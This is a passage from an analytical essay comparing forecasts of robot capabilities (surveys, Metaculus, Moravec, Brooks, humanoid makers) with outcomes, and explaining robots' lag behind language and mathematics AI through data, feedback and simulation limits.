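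A forecaster who does this can look accurate by luck. The 2016 respondents expected AI to achieve many tasks in five to ten years, and language models then achieved several of them in roughly that time. The 2022 respondents forecast similar waits just before ChatGPT appeared. According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks within three months of the survey's end, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The respondents also gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

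The 2016 survey's forecasts initially looked fairly accurate overall. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that respondents had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023 and that it had reached ten. Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

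When Levermore stretched all the forecasts by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26, and when he shortened them by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29. The forecasts therefore had no general bias towards early or late dates at that point. But an average over 32 tasks can hide opposite errors, such as hand tasks arriving later than forecast and mathematics arriving earlier. The score also depended on a few judgement calls. According to a note in the version posted by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the score was 0.19 until Levermore changed his mind about two milestones.

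### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI, only one of which requires a robot. Comparing their forecasts is a more direct way to estimate how much longer people expect physical ability to take.

| | Without a robot | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters, late December 2024 | 1,581 | 1,437 |
| Median date | October 2026 | January 2032 |
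| Middle half of the forecast | September 2025 – May 2029 | July 2027 – April 2043 |

The forecast dates for AI without a robot come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the dates for AI with a robot come from its *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The medians are a little over five years apart.

Metaculus's robot condition requires a system with suitable hardware to follow written instructions and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. A single demonstration is enough, so the condition is easier to meet than the survey's LEGO task, which covers any set.

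The five-year difference cannot all be attributed to the robot, because the questions differ in other ways. The easier one requires a good score on the SAT, a US college admissions test, as well as understanding ambiguous sentences and playing video games. The harder one requires expert answers in many fields, success in programming interviews, and passing a tougher Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine. If forecasters expected any of these to take longer than the model car task, the robot requirement would not make their forecast date any later.

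The gap could also understate the delay that forecasters expected the robot task to add. The easier question has its own requirements, such as the video game, which may have pushed its date back without affecting the other. Both questions also require one system to meet every condition, so a date can depend on whether anyone builds and tests such a system. Five years is therefore a rough guess at the delay forecasters expected and doesn't measure the actual delay.

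The forecast was also unstable. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that by February 2025 the median for the robot question had moved to April 2030, 21 months earlier than the December median. If the other median had not changed, the gap would have shrunk to about three and a half years. Alexander notes that the two forecasts have mostly moved together, and that the one for the easier question once dropped by more than 20 years after the release of a new language model. Forecasters seem to have been reacting to news about AI in general and giving little separate attention to robots.

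The surveys of researchers show a much larger gap, which may also involve physical work. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116, although the two milestones should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues mention that people might think of physical manipulation when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks, which could explain the gap. If so, many respondents left robots out of the better-known 2047 forecast. The researchers could not confirm this, and the occupation question also came after a list of specific jobs, which may have made people more cautious.

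### The 2026 panel on non-physical work

A newer survey avoided this ambiguity by excluding most physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. To count as artificial general intelligence, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as a person.

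The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it will not happen this century. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a higher point on the experts' conditional forecast:

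50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the date with an overall chance of one in two is about 2057.

Comparing this panel with the 2023 survey would give a negative estimate of the physical delay, because the survey's 2047 forecast covered all tasks, including physical ones, yet was earlier than the panel's forecast for non-physical work alone. Adding physical tasks to a milestone can't make it arrive sooner, so the difference must come from who answered and what they had to forecast. For example, the panel's question depends on when most of its members will agree that the milestone has been met, which could be years after a system first meets it.

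The panel may also be too cautious about mental work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. Panel members forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Expert forecasts about mathematics are a similar reason for caution. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened with the Navier–Stokes result, so the forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, which is not bad. But the experts had allowed about 15 years, and it took little more than one. They gave their 2050 date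 for non-physical work four months before that result.

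## Dated predictions by roboticists and companies

Unlike anonymous survey respondents, some roboticists have published dated predictions under their own names and returned to them for decades. Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, calculated in the 1980s and 1990s that robots would match people by about 2040. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list in 2018, mostly of things robots would not do soon. Companies that build humanoid robots have promised far more than either man.

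### From the retina to the brain

Moravec thought robots were clumsy because their computers were much too weak. To estimate how much computing power they needed, he started from the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. His *Rise of the Robots* (1999) gives the calculation.

The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

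1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The retina's processing layer weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much. If the rest of the brain does as much work per gram, then:

75,000 × 1 billion = 75 trillion instructions a second

Moravec rounded this up to 100 trillion, about a million times the power of a typical personal computer in 1999. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price was doubling every year at the time, after doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Twenty doublings would therefore take 20, 30 or 40 years, depending on the rate, and Moravec allowed 30 or 40.

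Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step, because nobody knew whether the rest of the brain works in a similar way. But an error there moves the date only slightly. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as estimated, computers need only 3.3 more doublings, or about five years at 18 months each. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he made a tenfold correction himself when he switched from scaling by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion operations a second, to scaling by volume, which gave 100 trillion.

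Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips at one-thirtieth of that power and argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov used and many other values would have sounded just as plausible.

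The theory also had to explain why robots improved so little between 1960 and 1990, even though computing became far cheaper. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) blames shrinking budgets. AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so they still had about a million instructions a second. By 1997 they had more than 100 million, and Moravec expected robots to start catching up.

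| Year of forecast | What Moravec expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A trillion operations a second, given a budget like the Apollo programme's | About ten years |
| 1978 | Machines equivalent to people | Perhaps the next decade |
| 1988 | Enough power for a humanlike robot in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | The same power in a $1,000 computer | By 2030 |
| 1991 | Robots with most human abilities | 2030–2040 |
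| 1999 | A mobile robot with human intelligence | By 2040 |
| 2003 | Robots with human-scale intelligence | Before 2050 |

The 1978 date comes from Moravec's essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, and the last one from a computing magazine article (Moravec 2003). The two earliest forecasts assumed a large effort to build the necessary computers, but that effort never happened. From 1988 on, he based his forecasts on falling prices instead, and his dates changed much less.

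### Computers on time, chores late

The forecasts of computing power were good. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that reaching this speed would take 22 years. It took 16, an overrun ratio of 0.73. By 2020, graphics cards for video games reached the same speed for under $1,000, ten years earlier than he had predicted for that price. His later figure of 100 trillion is harder to score, because graphics cards at around that price reach it mainly in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

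In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec expected robots to acquire skills in four stages as the necessary computing power became available. His 1999 article matched each stage to an animal.

| Dates | Computing power (instructions a second) | Planned abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 5 billion (lizard) | Moves around, handles most objects and follows fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | 100 billion (mouse) | Learns from its successes and failures |
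| 2020–2030 | 5 trillion (monkey) | Rehearses tasks in a simulation before doing them |
| 2030–2040 | 100 trillion (human) | Reasons |

Moravec expected first-stage robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010. Vacuuming came early, and Moravec (2003) described the first disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners in an encyclopedia article. But in February 2026 Rivière and Denain still found significant limits even in laboratory robots that took out the trash. The garbage forecast allowed 11 years and was unmet after 27, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is above 2.4. In 1991 Moravec had also expected first-stage robots to cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, but Rivière and Denain classed cooking even simple meals as early research.

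A shortage of computing power cannot explain this delay. Ordinary desktop computers passed the lizard's 5 billion instructions a second in the 2000s, but robots that could do almost any simple chore did not follow. Moravec had written that a result like this would be evidence against his theory. If robots still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers were powerful enough, he wrote, brains must have some ability that computers lack. He thought existing mechanical arms were adequate, so he did not consider the robot's body a likely obstacle, but Tesla's experience with robot hands in 2026 suggests that it is one.

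Moravec predicted more accurately how robots would learn. Rehearsal in simulation became important in roughly the decade he gave, as the running and table-tennis robots show, though their developers ran the simulations beforehand on other computers. In 1998 he also expected manufacturers to train large programs centrally and copy them into many robots, which is close to how companies use robot foundation models. But he got the order of the stages wrong. Machines that reason well, which he expected in the 2030s, arrived before machines that can reliably handle most household objects.

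### Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He wanted to temper expectations he considered irrational.

Brooks used three kinds of date. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2040" means by 2040, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) marks predictions green if they were accurate, red if too pessimistic and blue if too optimistic. A NET prediction turns green at the start of its year if the event has not happened yet.

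In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his list of predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. A few months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled every remaining item dated before 2030, some of them 18 months early.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | NET 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but people help the cars |
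| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A major city closes an area to human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date correct, second in "grave danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
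| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration; second date called early |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

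Brooks called some items early because he thinks hardware spreads slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then usually takes another 20 years or more to reach wide use, and hardware takes longer. If no laboratory can reliably show a robot helping someone out of bed in 2026, customers will not have one by 2028. This argument is strong for elder care, where a failure could injure someone.

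Brooks's forecast is less secure for taxis. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027. But Waymo had reached 15 by October 2026. If it keeps adding a city a month, it will have about 29 at the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right, but if it keeps tripling every ten months, it will pass 50 before then. The slower growth seems more likely, but he should have waited before scoring himself correct.

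### A taxi eight years early

Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about a taxi service that can take passengers anywhere in a major city. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He had forecast that such a service would take at least 14 years, and it took about six, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is at most 0.43.

He added a category called "hemming and hawing" rather than mark it as a miss. The category covers achievements that look like the predicted event but differ from what companies had promised. Waymo's cars send requests for advice to remote staff, and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions while they waited.

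These limitations are real and affect the cost of the service. But in 2020 Brooks had defined driverless as "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". Waymo says its staff advise the cars and do not drive them, so the service meets that definition. Brooks also accepted services with remote help for his 50-city prediction, which made his own claim harder to satisfy. Applying the same rule to the single-city item would turn it red.

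His better objection is that Waymo does not always go where passengers ask. It often dropped him some distance from his house, and the prediction specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. A strict scorer could therefore leave the prediction unresolved, but a forecaster who had relied on it would still have been badly surprised by Waymo's service in San Francisco in 2024.

(An easier item, for taxis with fixed stops, is NET 2022 in the 2020 scorecard but NET 2021 in the 2026 one. Waymo's public service near Phoenix began in October 2020, before either date, but Brooks had already argued that the suburb where it was testing was not a major city.)

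### Robot hands until 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the decade to 1 January 2036. He expects the success of the US self-driving car business to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and its profitability to depend on how often humans have to intervene. For humanoid robots, he predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system.

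Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. In his view, their methods treat a robot like a character in a video game and neglect the forces and inertia of physical contact. He also estimates that the danger from a walking robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight. Halving the weight would cut the danger to about an eighth, but a light robot cannot carry much or support an elderly person who leans on it.

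Events since January 2026 mostly support his prediction about hands. Google DeepMind's July model still failed most of its attempts to screw in a light bulb with fingered hands. His safety prediction has also held up so far. Organisers of the Beijing half marathon, for example, kept robots and people apart.

Some of his supporting claims have not held up, however. In January he wrote that humanoids could not get up after a fall, although small humanoids at RoboCup had done so for years. He also wrote that humanoids had demonstrated no practical work and that every in-person demonstration of manipulation relied on teleoperation. By November, a humanoid had sorted brackets autonomously on Mercedes-Benz production lines, though only in a proof of concept.

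The prediction may also come true without mattering much, because robots may become useful at many tasks long before anyone builds a good artificial hand. Physical Intelligence's robots used keys and turned socks inside out with simple grippers, and Brooks himself expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels and often two-fingered grippers. The prediction is also very hard to prove wrong, because Brooks sets no threshold for "pathetic" and allows that the dexterity of robots in use may improve markedly by 2036 and still deserve the word.

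### What the humanoid companies promised

In July 2024, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. If Tesla meets the new date, the overrun ratio for his original forecast of production for other companies will be about 1.4.

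Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reported that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week in September, but that hands broke and suppliers could not keep up. A month later, Tesla described its production as an "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). 易 writes that the first line is designed to build a million robots a year. Musk said that reaching about that rate, 20,000 a week, would take at least another year.

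Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its first robots practise tasks and generate training data to make later robots useful. Building these alone would take 33 to 67 weeks at 300 a week. They would count as production, and perhaps as use inside Tesla, but they will not do productive work.

Other companies have published figures for work done. Figure's chief executive spoke in early 2025 of shipping 100,000 humanoids over four years. Figure says its robots loaded about 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant that year, or about 72 an hour. Agility opened a factory designed to make 10,000 robots a year, and said in November 2025 that its humanoid, Digit, had moved 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. That work began in mid-2024, so the average was roughly 200 a day. These were real jobs sustained over months, which is better evidence than a video, but each was a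 single, repetitive task, done on a tiny scale compared with the planned production.

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has sold far more humanoids and said it shipped over 5,500 in 2025. But it had reported that all the humanoids it sold in 2024 went to research, education and consumers rather than industry. Such sales show that the robots are affordable and sturdy enough for a laboratory or a stage. The robots at the Beijing games in August 2026 were also there to compete, not to do industrial work.

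The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 home robot, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. The company offered remote operators for chores the robot could not yet do. A delivered Neo would count as a sale to a household, but an owner who relied on those operators would be paying partly for remote human labor.

Rodney Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expected robots in 10% of US households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. The total number of humanoids worldwide is uncertain. A Robots In Life blog post, *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*, gives a figure of more than 15,000 shipped, which is at best a rough guide. The predicted number is nearly 900 times that figure.

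Some of the industry's engineers hold views closer to Brooks's. He quotes Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, as saying that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Moravec wrote that factories in the 1990s rejected mobile robots that got lost or fell down stairs after a month of perfect operation, but tolerated a failure after six months. None of the figures for parts and containers measures how long a humanoid runs between failures.

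### One belief, two scores

A sceptic and a founder can have very different track records even if neither knows more than the other. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that useful home robots will go on sale before 2028. By that estimate, the sceptic who publishes "no earlier than 2028" has a 90% chance of being right, while the founder who announces a launch before 2028 has a 10% chance.

A NET prediction also counts as correct even if its date is much too early. Brooks's prediction about help for the elderly will be just as correct if such robots arrive in 2060 as in 2028. Only a BY date can expose that error, and dexterous hands are the only robotics item in the table with one. A long list of correct NET predictions is therefore good evidence against earlier promised dates, but poor evidence about when the predicted events will happen.

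Giving each prediction a probability would help. If "no earlier than" means a 10% chance of an earlier arrival, each correct prediction has a Brier score of 0.01 and each miss scores 0.81. Ten predictions with one miss would average:

(9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09

If Brooks meant a 10% chance of being wrong, he should expect about one miss in ten predictions, so an early taxi service would do little damage to his record. The same miss would be much more embarrassing if he meant a 1% chance. He has not given a percentage, so readers cannot tell which he meant.

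Founders have stronger reasons to give optimistic dates, because an early date can attract investors, engineers and customers, and missing it usually does them little harm. Companies can also choose which milestone to announce, as Tesla did with the start of Optimus production. But a missed commercial date can make a founder's forecast of the technology look worse than it was, since a shortage of parts can delay a robot that already works.

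Brooks has interests too. He has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses that might otherwise buy humanoids. The company published an extract from his 2026 review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, on its website. This does not make his arguments wrong, but one would expect a competitor to be pessimistic about walking robots. Musk's statement in October that investors should not expect large Optimus sales in 2027 is more informative, because he had strong reasons to say the opposite.

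## Why robots have trailed AI for language and mathematics

Moravec blamed weak computers for clumsy robots, but robots stayed clumsy after their computers had become fast enough. Computing power doesn't look like the main limit today either. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the largest models for robot manipulation typically train with about 1% of the computing power that leading models in other fields use, so their developers are probably short of something else. A good account also has to explain why robots' running improved quickly while their use of their hands improved slowly.

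### A billion years of practice

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for his paradox in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain the results of a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On his account, seeing and moving feel easier than reasoning because we are much better at them, and machines can catch up with us sooner at reasoning because we are still beginners at it.

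Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that evolution cannot have stored these skills in the brain directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100,000 gigabytes. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general layout and how it learns. Erdil concludes that evolution gave us especially good learning methods for skills that are both old and important for survival. Such skills also look easy because people differ little in them, and we tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform everyone else.

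Erdil therefore predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The prediction has held up well so far, but language models were already good at code when Erdil made it, so this was an easy test.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has never been properly tested. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he imagines a chart of all tasks by their difficulty for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind and focus on tasks where people and machines differ, so they see a strong negative relationship between the two difficulties that might disappear if they counted every task. A forum post, *Moravec's paradox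 comes from the availability heuristic*, made a similar argument earlier. Narayanan also notes that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning rapidly improved object recognition around 2012.

His criticism weakens the paradox as a general law, but the survey tasks still show that some physical skills experts had expected early have lagged. In the same essay, from January 2026, he calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, a claim that now looks wrong for mathematics.

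Running is a bigger problem for the evolutionary explanation. Animals have walked and run for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than our ancestors have used tools. If older skills were harder for machines, robots should have mastered tools before running. Instead, they outran the best human sprinters in the same summer that a leading robot model failed most of its attempts to screw in a light bulb.

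### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. There is no comparable record of physical skill, because nobody writes down the exact movements and forces they use to fold a shirt.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to measure the shortage. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he explains that he calculated how long a person would take to read the text that trains a large language model, and got about 100,000 years. Round numbers give a similar result. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a token averages three-quarters of a word, and the reader manages 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

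15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that the largest dataset from teleoperated robots contains about one year of data. Eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data, so at that rate it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

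Other kinds of data have since grown very quickly.

| Data | Hours | Years, if continuous | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, August 2025 (Goldberg) | About 9,000 | 1 | Robots under human control |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | About 190,000 | 22 | Robots sorting parcels |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | Over 100,000 | 11 | People using handheld grippers |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
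| DYNA-2, August 2026 | Over 1 million | 114 | First-person video of people |
| Text for a large language model | About 877 million | 100,000 | Reading time |

The text is about 100,000 times as long as the largest teleoperated dataset of August 2025, but only about 900 times as long as DYNA-2's video. If the largest dataset doubled every year from the size of DYNA-2's video, it would match the text in about ten years.

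But the largest datasets became so large because people collected data without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes teleoperation as slow, costly and dependent on hardware. Xiaomi instead had people carry grippers with cameras through homes, shops and factories, and collected only about 7,200 hours of data with its own robots. Video of bare hands costs even less to collect, but Peike Li, an AI researcher, points out that video doesn't record the forces and contact signals involved. Ambi's data come from robots, but those robots were all sorting or stacking packages.

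Simply counting years may also exaggerate the problem. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from a smaller target of 2 trillion tokens and estimates that one robot would need 70,000 years to collect them. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, and that simulation and human video each reduce the need for robot data tenfold:

70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

According to the essay, the benefits of simulation and video may not multiply like this. If neither helps with the contact between a gripper and an object, the same fleet would need 70 years.

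A better learning method could also make the gap matter less, since children learn to handle objects in a few years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that if AI found a way to learn from far fewer examples, even inside a data centre, the method would very likely work for physical tasks too. Human learning evolved for hunting but also works for string theory. This is a good reason not to treat 100,000 years as a forecast, though robots have still lagged so far.

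### What more data has bought

More data usually makes robots better, as we would expect if a lack of data is holding them back. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, combined results from many papers and found that robot models improve predictably as data, computing power and model size increase. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* compared models of three sizes and found that adding data helped more than enlarging the model.

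Some of the training data can come from videos of people. *HumanScale* (2026) found that first training a model on human video can work better than first training it on the same number of hours of robot data. Physical Intelligence roughly doubled its model's performance on four tests by adding human video. In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs in a carton, and the human video showed how to sort them by colour.

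The gains are real but expensive. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video, and then gave each the same robot demonstrations. They tested the models on 50 simulated tasks with random clutter, lighting and table heights. As the video increased 500-fold, success rose from 21.5% to 42.9%, or about 7.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Continuing that line to 90% would take about six more tenfold increases:

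50,000 hours × 1,000,000 = 50 billion hours

That is 5.7 million years of video. A linear trend can't be relied on to hold that far, but the estimate shows why more data alone may be an impractical solution. Improving the model's design can help more than adding data. With 100 hours of video, Ma and colleagues raised the success rate from 8.4% to 21.5% by changing how the model represented movements and letting it choose actions using its own predictions of future video.

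When 45,900 hours of human data were added to 14,600 hours of robot data, physical robots' average success on 20 tasks rose from 20% to 30.5%, without any training on those tasks.

Dyna Robotics trained its model, DYNA-2, on up to a million hours of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the model's score on 14 tasks, after further robot training, was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Dyna Robotics (2026) says performance improves without plateauing, but the last tenfold increase in video added only eight points, compared with 17 for the one before. Performance on a single task can improve much more suddenly. Versions trained on up to 100,000 hours never turned a key in a lockbox, but the version trained on a million hours succeeded 90% of the time.

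More data can also make a robot worse. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) reports a test in which the success rate rose from 55% with no human video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% with 5,000. Those models learned from labels describing the hand movements in the videos, while models that learned their own codes for the movements kept improving and reached 85%. Each figure comes from only 60 trials, so part of the fall may be chance, but label quality seems to matter as well as the number of hours.

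The most encouraging results come from Generalist, a robotics company whose first model trained on 270,000 hours of data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Five months later, the company's GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on several simple tasks, compared with 64% for the earlier model and 19% for models without the broad initial training. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. But Generalist also changed its training methods and chose the tasks, and it says not every task it tried reached 99%. The results are good evidence that data can largely solve a known task, but weaker evidence that robots will succeed in unfamiliar kitchens.

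### A million attempts

Mathematics also has the advantage of fast, automatic feedback. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, often within seconds. Software can be checked in a similar way with tests. A developer can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the successful ones, without anyone reading them. Narayanan suggests that AI is worse at legal reasoning partly because no program can immediately identify which of its arguments are good.

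A physical attempt takes as long as the task does, and then someone has to put everything back. Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds to try to hang up a shirt, and a person needs another 30 to take it down. The robot could make 1,440 attempts a day, so a million attempts would take almost two years, even if it never broke down.

Developers can run attempts in parallel, but this is much more expensive with robots than with software. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours, or about 100 years of combined effort. Copying a software agent takes only more computing power, whereas a company that wants 10,000 robots has to build, house and repair them. Tesla plans to run attempts in parallel by having thousands of Optimus robots practise tasks.

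Easy checking is only part of the reason that AI for language and mathematics moved ahead of robots. Language models wrote good essays years before they solved famous problems in mathematics, even though no program can reliably tell whether an essay is good. They learned to write mainly from vast amounts of text. The shortage of robot data therefore explains more of robots' lag behind language, while slow feedback matters more for their lag behind mathematics.

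If feedback matters this much, robots should improve fastest at skills that a sensor can score and that need no cleanup between attempts. Running meets both conditions, because the score is the distance covered and a robot that falls only has to get up.

### Why simulation works better for legs

Simulation can replace many slow physical trials. In sim-to-real training, developers build a virtual copy of the robot with the same weights, joints and motor limits. Thousands of copies run at once, faster than real time, while a learning program trains a controller by reinforcing the movements that score well. The developers usually vary friction, weight and delays at random so that the controller does not depend on exact values. They then load it onto the physical robot, whose true properties should fall within the range used in training.

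This works well for running because engineers know the robot's body in detail and its feet mostly touch firm ground. Each contact is short, and the robot can correct a slightly bad landing with its next step. Acrobatics can be even easier, since a robot in mid-air touches nothing. *Marketing's Paradox*, from the automation trade association A3, quotes an MIT instructor as saying that "Flipping is easier than walking" for robots.

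Robot hands have to handle many objects whose properties nobody has measured. Goldberg explains that the outcome of handling an object depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations, and friction from microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Soft objects are even harder to handle than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways, and each fold changes how the rest of the cloth moves.

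Some researchers hope to replace hand-built simulators with world models, which learn from video to predict what happens next. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*. They trained world models on 300 to 30,000 hours of video of people handling objects, and measured how closely the predicted outlines of hands and objects matched the real ones in new places.

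The models became good at predicting hands but remained much worse at predicting what the hands did to objects. In one example, the best model placed a person's hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong throughout. Models given a moving skeleton of the person's arms and hands predicted hands better with 1,000 hours of video than models without it did with 30,000 hours. The skeleton did not solve the problem with objects. Dong and colleagues improved the object predictions by making the training focus more on the objects being moved, but a large gap remained.

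Simulation can still help robots handle objects when the physics need not be exact. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a short task after seeing one demonstration. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. A physical robot could also follow some demonstrations from a simulator, even though the model had never trained on simulated data. The simulator only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned how to handle objects from real data.

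Ace, the table-tennis robot, shows that simulation can also work for arms, even when the task depends on contact and spin. But Ace always hit the same kind of ball with the same racket. The important difference between tasks is therefore the number of unfamiliar contacts, which is small for table tennis and large for housework.

If this explanation is right, simulation should help robots handle rigid, familiar objects before cloth, food and loose cables. Robots learned to fold towels early even though towels are soft, but developers taught that skill mainly through demonstrations rather than simulation.

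### Motors, hands and touch

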